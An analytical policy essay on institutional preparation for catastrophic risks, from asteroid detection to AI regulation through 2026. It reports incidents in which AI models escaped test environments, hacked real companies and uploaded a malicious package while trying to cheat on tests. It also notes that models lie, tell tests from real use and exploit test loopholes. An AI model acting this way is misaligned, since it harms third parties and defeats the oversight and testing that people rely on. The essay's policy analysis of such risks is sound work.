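Mainzer leads NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to solve this problem. Funding constraints delayed its planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The telescope should then take 10 to 12 years to reach the goal, which would be about two decades late.

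In July 2026, China announced plans for its own network to warn of dangerous asteroids, including spacecraft to spot those coming from the direction of the sun (Jones (2026), *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*). By early December 2026, astronomers had found a few hundred fewer near-Earth asteroids than in 2025, according to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026).

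Preventing an asteroid impact requires deflecting the asteroid as well as finding it. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time it takes to complete an orbit by about 33 minutes. In November 2026 the European probe Hera arrived and found that the crash had flattened one side of Dimorphos. DART showed that engineers can move an asteroid, but as of February 2026 no country had a deflection system ready to use, according to The Washington Times (2026).

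### Which features predict early action?

| Feature | Year 2000 | Ozone treaty | Asteroids over 1 km | Asteroids over 140 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date of harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Low cost | No | Uncertain at first, later lower than expected | Yes | No |
| Ready remedy | Yes | For sprays, but only partly for other uses | Yes | No, it needed a better telescope |
| Few actors | No | Few producers, but many users and governments | Yes | Yes |
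| Responsible office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but thinly staffed |
| Result | Most repairs done in time | Treaty signed before proof | Goal met slightly late | Goal missed |

Three chosen successes can't show how often a feature leads to early action, because they leave out failures that had the same feature. Britain, for example, had a board responsible for pandemic readiness, but it stopped meeting for a year. Low cost doesn't guarantee early action either, since American regulators took forty years to restrict growth promoters that farmers could give up cheaply.

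But successes can show that a feature isn't essential for early action. Governments acted on ozone depletion and asteroids without knowing when the harm would come, as the Dutch did with their Delta Programme. Organisations fixed the Y2K bug despite the high cost and the huge number of people involved, though they had an unusually strong incentive because each protected itself by fixing its own systems.

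The two asteroid goals make the most useful comparison, because the same agency was responsible for both and neither threat had a known date. NASA met the goal that existing methods could achieve cheaply and missed the one that required an expensive new telescope. Having an office for the work didn't make up for the lack of that telescope. In 2014 auditors found that the asteroid programme still had only one dedicated staff member, an executive, although its budget had grown tenfold in five years, according to *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds*.

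## What has prompted action on advanced AI so far?

Between 2022 and 2026, most government and company decisions about advanced AI followed either a striking new capability or a date already written into law. Nobody can calculate when more capable systems will arrive, and governments and companies have had to prepare for them while disagreeing about the timing and the danger. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI models had broken into real companies' systems, but the main response by December was a set of voluntary promises.

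### ChatGPT and the first rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months the chatbot had an estimated 100 million users. It showed politicians and the public what AI could do, though it hadn't caused a disaster. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known researchers, signed an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for six months, but no leading developer did.

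The European Union could respond with legislation because it already had a draft. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament added such rules in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration listed cybersecurity risks and loss of control among the dangers but created no obligations. Britain also turned a £100 million taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which tests models but can't stop a company from releasing one. The United States founded a smaller institute.

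Days before the summit, President Joe Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Companies also made promises. In September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

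### The EU's deadlines

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to withdraw them, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

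These are the strongest legal powers any government has used or gained in the cases covered here, but few people are available to use them. The evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission who their main contact for AI enforcement was.

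The EU has also postponed part of the law. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to comply.

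*Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Danish Standards, notes that one official reason for the EU's delay of its AI rules was that the technical standards companies need weren't ready. That is a reasonable ground for waiting, and organisations that put off replacing their encryption before 2024 had a similar one. But EU politicians also presented the delay as a way to protect European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the rules demand too much and argues that the delay allowed more time without fixing them.

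The postponed rules matter less for the dangers discussed at Bletchley than the rules for the most advanced models, which kept their original dates.

### California and New York

American states also passed binding laws without an AI disaster. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder law based partly on their report. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a similar law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

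Congress's inaction gave the states a reason to act on AI first, but Congress could still override their laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House published a draft bill in June 2026 that would do so for three years.

### Why did Washington change course?

The Trump administration had wanted to develop AI quickly with few restrictions, but in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs the tests. It is the renamed American safety institute, which was set up in the response to ChatGPT, so officials could use an existing organisation.

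The capabilities of new models, rather than harm they had done, prompted action. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials had become alarmed that advanced models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks. According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos apparently hastened the White House's discussions.

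Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release. He cancelled the event, telling reporters he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reports. After industry objected, the order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

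The order is also voluntary. Companies don't need approval to release a model, and the order gives the government no power to punish those that refuse to take part, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August the government and the leading developers agreed on a framework for these reviews but kept it private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether anyone is following it.

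### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Stan, the models were trying to cheat on the test.

Other companies then disclosed similar cases. Anthropic reported four between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they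 did. Meta also confirmed an incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), as did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These were warning shots because they made a larger danger plain while there was still time to respond. Some people inside OpenAI had foreseen the danger. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins.

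The EU's new powers took effect within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure only because the AI Act had set the date two years earlier. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

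The main American response came on 29 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to strengthen its internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

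*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Outside auditors could still make a difference if they can report freely, and the accord's text leaves open making these steps law later. Within a week, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

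The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help them avoid mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but it would not prevent an escape. Asked about cooperation with China, Trump said, "Why would I want to do anything?" He and President Xi Jinping met again in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

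### Promises made and withdrawn

Company promises are easy to withdraw. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. The players in the climate games faced the same problem, since each would pay only if the others did. The argument is serious, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The main change since then was that keeping the promise might soon be expensive.

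In November more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision, according to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement.

A company can also slow down without having promised to. The day before the White House accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

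On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

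A shared limit would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because all developers would stop at the same point. But they first need a measure they all trust. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. No one knows which score would be dangerous either, and groups in the experiments cooperated badly when they didn't know where the threshold was.

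Two international appeals for action on AI came in November. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

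The table lists the main steps of 2026. "None reported" means that news coverage mentions no public budget for the measure.

| Step in 2026 | Probable trigger | Binding on companies? | Public money | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (February) | Competition | No, and the original promise wasn't either | Not applicable | In effect |
| American testing agreements (May) and order (June) | New models' hacking ability | No | Existing agency | In effect, with unpublished terms |
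| EU enforcement powers (August) | Date set in 2024 | Yes | Yes, for a small staff | In force |
| US–China incident channel (September) | Xi's visit, after the break-ins | No | None reported | Agreed |
| White House accord (September) | Break-ins during tests | No | None reported | Signed |
| Paris Call (November) | No single event | No | None reported | Signed |
| UN appeal (November) | No single event | No | None | Request only |
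| OpenAI's proposed limits (November) | No single event | No | None | Proposal only |

The EU's powers are the only step in the table that binds companies and the only one that followed a legal deadline. The break-ins may still lead to laws, since Congress has had only a few months to respond. But South Korea passed its first laws in response to MERS within months of the outbreak.

### A danger found before release

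Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in today's encryption while testing unreleased models, and this led to much faster action. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic, the two companies sped up their own move to new encryption, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks.

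This is the best evidence so far that testing before release can give defenders a head start. It worked partly because an approved replacement already existed. No such remedy exists for a model that escapes its test environment.

The companies also had good reasons to cooperate, since fixing encryption protects their own systems and doesn't require them to give up a product. Cooperation would be harder if a model were found too dangerous to release at all, because the developer would lose money by acting on the finding.

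The response was also narrow. It speeds up the repair of one weakness but doesn't require other developers to look for dangerous capabilities or report them. As the two companies point out, "American labs are not the only research labs", so another developer could find the same weaknesses and tell nobody.

### Did the forecasts lag, or the institutions?

Some people expected AI to improve this quickly, which makes slow preparation harder to excuse. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

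For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Earlier forecasts look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with what happened by the end of that year:

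| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath result was already above Todd's 32% a year before his deadline, so the two figures may cover different sets of problems. The survey's respondents chose to take part and may have followed AI more closely than most people. Even so, their errors were in the same direction as Todd's, and the largest was in hacking, the ability that alarmed officials in Washington a few months later.

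Forecasters can also expect too much. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Most are predictions that something will happen within a year, so when one is wrong, it is often because the event didn't happen in time. Many concern business and politics, which may change more slowly than the models themselves.

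Forecasts lagged events, but institutions lagged much further. The EU could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The superforecasters' revenue estimate was late by at least five months. Errors probably grow when people forecast further ahead, but correcting this one would have removed only a small part of the EU's delay.

Governments had also acknowledged the risks before most of these forecasts were made. The Bletchley declaration named cybersecurity and loss of control as risks in November 2023, almost three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. When Trump cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30, the reported reasons were industry's objections and competition with China. A more accurate forecast of what the models could do wouldn't have addressed either.

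## How well do these precedents predict preparation for transformative AI?

The earlier cases are a fairly good guide to how institutions will prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They are a poor guide to how much time institutions will have, because companies and countries are competing to build transformative AI, whereas nobody competes to create a flood or a virus.

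### Predictions that could fail

The record supports four predictions about AI. They are rough, because the cases are few and most are famous.

| Prediction | Basis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will publish plans for AI emergencies years before they can carry them out | 173 countries have a plan for antimicrobial resistance, but only 22% of countries report full funding and implementation | Within three years of publishing a plan, most governments have paid for it and passed an independent test of it |
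| Governments will fix specific weaknesses that have a ready remedy before they control the wider danger | South Korea's fast test approval, the move to new encryption | The United States requires developers to prove they can contain their models before it finishes moving its most important systems to new encryption, due in 2031 |
| Voluntary measures adopted after an incident will lapse | Flood insurance policies, the American mask stockpile | In September 2029, all six companies that signed the White House accord still use independent auditors, though no law requires it |
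| Institutions will act faster on new estimates from insiders who control the remedy than on outsiders' warnings | Encryption deadlines in 2026 | Over the next several warnings, outsiders get an equally fast response |

The EU is already a partial exception to the prediction about narrow action, because its AI Act covers loss of control as well as narrower risks. If its AI Office ordered a model's withdrawal over the risk of loss of control in the next few years, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

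AI incidents may also come too often for attention to fade, which is why the test for voluntary measures is whether the auditors remain rather than continued press coverage.

The prediction about insiders applies only to those whose employers control the remedy, as in the encryption case. It has to be this narrow because OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Most of the evidence for the prediction comes from the encryption case, so only new cases can test it.

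### What is different about AI?

Lead time may matter most. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years after proposing its AI Act.

Suppose clear evidence of danger appears two years before serious harm. A government that needs five years to respond would have to start three years before the evidence appears. If already having the staff and legal powers cut its response time to eighteen months, it could wait for the evidence and still act in time.

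The companies building AI also profit from it. Kolt (2024) argues that they underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of any harm. In the closest earlier case, farm antibiotics, farmers and drug companies profited from the practice that caused the harm, and American restrictions took forty years.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about competition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies once raced to cut safety costs, and that regulation ended those races by making companies pay for poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has a strong safety record and has prospered, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then closed. But many of the older rules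 came only after years of deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that social media companies have faced much less pressure, because it is hard to prove which harms their products caused. Some harms from AI will be just as hard to trace.

Experts disagree about whether the worst danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that acts against its makers' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question.

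If AI risk were like that, waiting would have option value. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect experts to keep disagreeing about AI, because the experts start from worldviews that evidence is unlikely to reconcile. If so, a government would gain very little by waiting for agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that help whichever side is right, rather than wait.

It may also be hard to measure how close the danger is, because AI models, unlike the sea level a tide gauge records, can behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability.

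On the other hand, AI, unlike a rising sea, can help defenders. An AI model can find a flaw in software before attackers do, as happened with encryption. But people still have to install the repair, and hospitals, schools and grid operators often lack the staff to do it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

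| Feature of AI | Closest precedent | Effect on lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly little time between clear evidence and harm | Swine flu in 1976 | More likely |
| Builders profit and compete | Antibiotics in animal feed | More likely |
| Experts dispute whether the danger is real | CFCs before 1988 | More likely |
| Nobody knows how much protection is enough | Experiments with an unknown threshold | More likely |
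| Tests may miss the danger | None close | More likely |
| A few companies control the leading models | Browsers' rejection of SHA-1 | Less likely, while it lasts |
| AI can find and repair weaknesses | Encryption in 2026 | Less likely for narrow technical problems |

The shortage of time is the most serious of these. Competition and disagreement mainly slow institutions down, which would matter much less if they had decades to prepare.

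The control a few companies have may not last. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard that only the leading companies adopt may therefore provide only a few months of protection.

### The case against waiting for a warning shot

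Some people believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone, and they want governments to halt the most advanced AI development now. They don't think a smaller disaster will persuade governments in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt, argues that an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't make a clumsy mistake first. Any warning would come from a weaker system, so people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. Models had already lied, cheated and tried to escape in laboratory tests by August 2025, and most of the public showed little concern.

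The website also cites COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether the virus leaked from a laboratory. The website argues that even the possibility should have been enough to ban the small amount of research that makes viruses more dangerous. But in August 2025 such research continued with few restrictions.

Supporters of a halt also stress that many things would have to go right for a disaster to lead to one. A pandemic designed with AI's help would be frightening, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Even if they did, governments might respond by buying vaccines and funding more AI to design them.

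Suppose a warning leads to effective limits on AI only if it comes early enough, shocks people, surprises them, points clearly to AI and turns them against further development. If each condition independently has a 60% chance of being met, a warning has only about an 8% chance of meeting all five. There may be many warnings, though, and ten independent ones would give about a 55% chance that at least one works. But warnings aren't independent, because people who have ignored several may find the next one easier to ignore.

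The break-ins of July 2026 support the pessimists. They were about as clear a warning as possible without much harm, yet the main American response was a voluntary accord. The faster response to the encryption findings is a weak counterexample because a remedy was already available.

This is a strong argument against relying on a warning shot, but it does not show that governments would agree to a halt without one. A halt would be very expensive and would have to bind rival countries before anyone had proved the danger. None of the earlier successes faced all three difficulties. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had proof, but they began with modest cuts that they could tighten later.

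Winter and Bullock also doubt that stopping research in democracies would make the world safer, since authoritarian countries would almost certainly continue theirs. Supporters of a halt can reply that they want all countries to stop, and that when everyone's life is at stake, poor odds are a reason to try harder. That is a fair reply, but poor odds are also a reason to prepare for the likely case that no halt happens.

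### Building the capacity to act later

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now and build up their ability to write good ones quickly. Their proposal, which they call "radical optionality", covers reporting duties for developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security against theft, and hiring. They think there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, and that nobody can yet say which rules it will need.

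A measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could still be worthwhile if the stakes are high enough. Suppose an AI testing agency costs $5 billion over ten years, and there is a 5% chance that it will face a danger that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the agency would prevent 5% of that damage, its expected benefit is $25 billion, five times its cost. If it would prevent only 1%, it breaks even.

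The result therefore depends on how useful the agency is in an emergency. Britain's pandemic readiness board and NASA's thinly staffed asteroid programme are reasons for caution. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that both the EU and the United States struggle to hire AI experts, partly because companies can pay many times more.

One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the officials, and that information-gathering is hard to abuse. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use those to punish its opponents. This makes the proposal safer, but a government might learn of an urgent danger and still lack the legal power to stop it.

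### Can society absorb the shock instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society more slowly than its abilities improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that the transformation will happen "over decades". Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt at their own pace. AI might design a drug in days, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to run them.

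They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could speed up everything else. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is a good example of waiting while gathering evidence.

Their main remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can search their own computers for flaws. Like South Korea's quarantine rules, these defences work against more than one threat, in this case human attackers as well as AI. They also don't all fail if one company's model leaks.

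The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects much of this. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly or that firm limits will hold back its progress, and it objects to giving risks lower priority because they are "speculative". Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption could therefore make things worse by holding back defenders more than attackers.

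A bigger problem is that resilience needs many institutions to spend money and keep working together, which they did badly in the earlier cases. Kapoor and Narayanan agree, and blame weak state capacity in the United States. They note that politicians find it easier to put burdens on AI companies than to coordinate agencies, legislatures and local services. Narayanan writes in his slides, of preparation for catastrophic risks, that "we have work to do but we're on track". That is hard to reconcile with the November essay, which calls resilience the most neglected defence. The worldwide shortfall in pandemic funding suggests the essay is more accurate.

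### What if a shock brings the wrong response?

A disaster may bring quick action that does little good. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the American government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do this, which fits the pattern Birkland described.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe a case closer to AI. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online. Congress later passed a narrower version. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience will eventually feel forced to impose harsher and less effective restrictions, such as requiring a licence for every new AI model.

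A shock could also speed up the race. After an attack that used AI, developers could argue, sometimes correctly, that defenders need stronger models. A military success with AI would probably lead rival governments to invest more. This is a reason to work out responses in advance, because ministers in a crisis tend to choose from the proposals they already have.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer or government states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the main attraction is that people can agree to such a commitment without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. London's flood plan has the same advantage because it ties action to measurements rather than dates.

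Sixteen companies made safety promises in Seoul, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies have had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof of harm, because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

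Promises to pause have done worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI and that its reviewers share its concerns, so its grades may be harsh. But anyone can check whether a company has changed a written pledge.

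The most likely reason for the difference is that a company that adds safeguards can still sell its model, while one that pauses may lose customers to a rival. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's change of policy, concludes that Anthropic's experiment in restricting itself is over. It adds that, according to Anthropic, the earlier commitments had been good for safety even though they were only softly binding.

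Outsiders can't always tell whether a company has weakened a policy or sensibly updated it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments had become vaguer or weaker without a clear justification, and recommends judging changes against a published log of reasons. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, which is the same mistake Britain made when it planned only for flu.

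The threshold must also leave enough time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, scores rise by 20 points a year, and new safeguards take eighteen months. Work then has to start at 70. If the test might understate a model's ability by 10 points, work has to start at 60. If scores also rise twice as fast, it has to start at 30. When progress is fast enough, a well-designed if-then rule may require work to start immediately.

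A poorly chosen measure can become useless within months. California's vetoed 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it exaggerates how far DeepSeek's spending fell below the limit. Still, had the bill become law, the state would have needed another law to change the limit. Winter and Bullock recommend letting a regulator update such definitions.

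The earlier cases suggest that if-then rules will work best if they bind every competitor and someone other than the developer measures the danger. The Environment Agency tracks the level of the Thames and doesn't profit from a low reading, whereas AI developers mostly test their own models.

### Draft laws, permanent offices and exercises

Legislation prepared in advance has one of the best records of any remedy, as South Korea showed after MERS and the EU after ChatGPT. But a draft may address the wrong problem. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Legislators can reduce this risk by drafting powers and procedures first and leaving technical details until they are needed.

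Institutions can also make later action harder by mistake. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. If Congress had adopted the ban, it might have taken years to replace the missing state rules, since it passed only 27 laws in 2023.

Permanent offices helped when they had money and a clear task, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did after Chernobyl. According to Winter and Bullock, Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart. They suggest a reserve of private experts whom the American government could call on in an emergency, which would cost much less than matching company salaries all year.

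Exercises often reveal gaps that then go unfixed, as Exercise Cygnus showed. A useful AI exercise might test whether a developer could find and shut down a model that had copied itself to other companies' computers, and establish who could order those companies to help. Before the exercise ends, each lesson needs a named official, a budget and a date for a repeat test.

### Rules that gather evidence

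Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Politicians can also use a demand for evidence to avoid acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how members of Congress opposed California's 2024 bill, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked for an evidence-based approach when he vetoed it. They had a point, since the bill would have imposed liability for harms nobody had yet seen. But for some dangers, such evidence appears only when it is too late to prevent them, and developers hold much of the early evidence that does exist.

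Rules that make companies share information avoid most of this dilemma, because they take little effort to follow and are useful whether the danger proves large or small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government roughly one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency and incident reporting, although they disagree with many safety advocates about how dangerous AI is.

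Whistleblower protection would bring in evidence that companies might prefer not to report. California's 2025 law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if managing such risks is part of their job. A company could still fire an engineer on another team for reporting a danger that broke no law.

More information may not lead to action, as the long American delay over antibiotics in animal feed showed. A reporting rule for AI should therefore specify which findings would require a response, such as a second escape from a test environment, as well as who must respond and by when.
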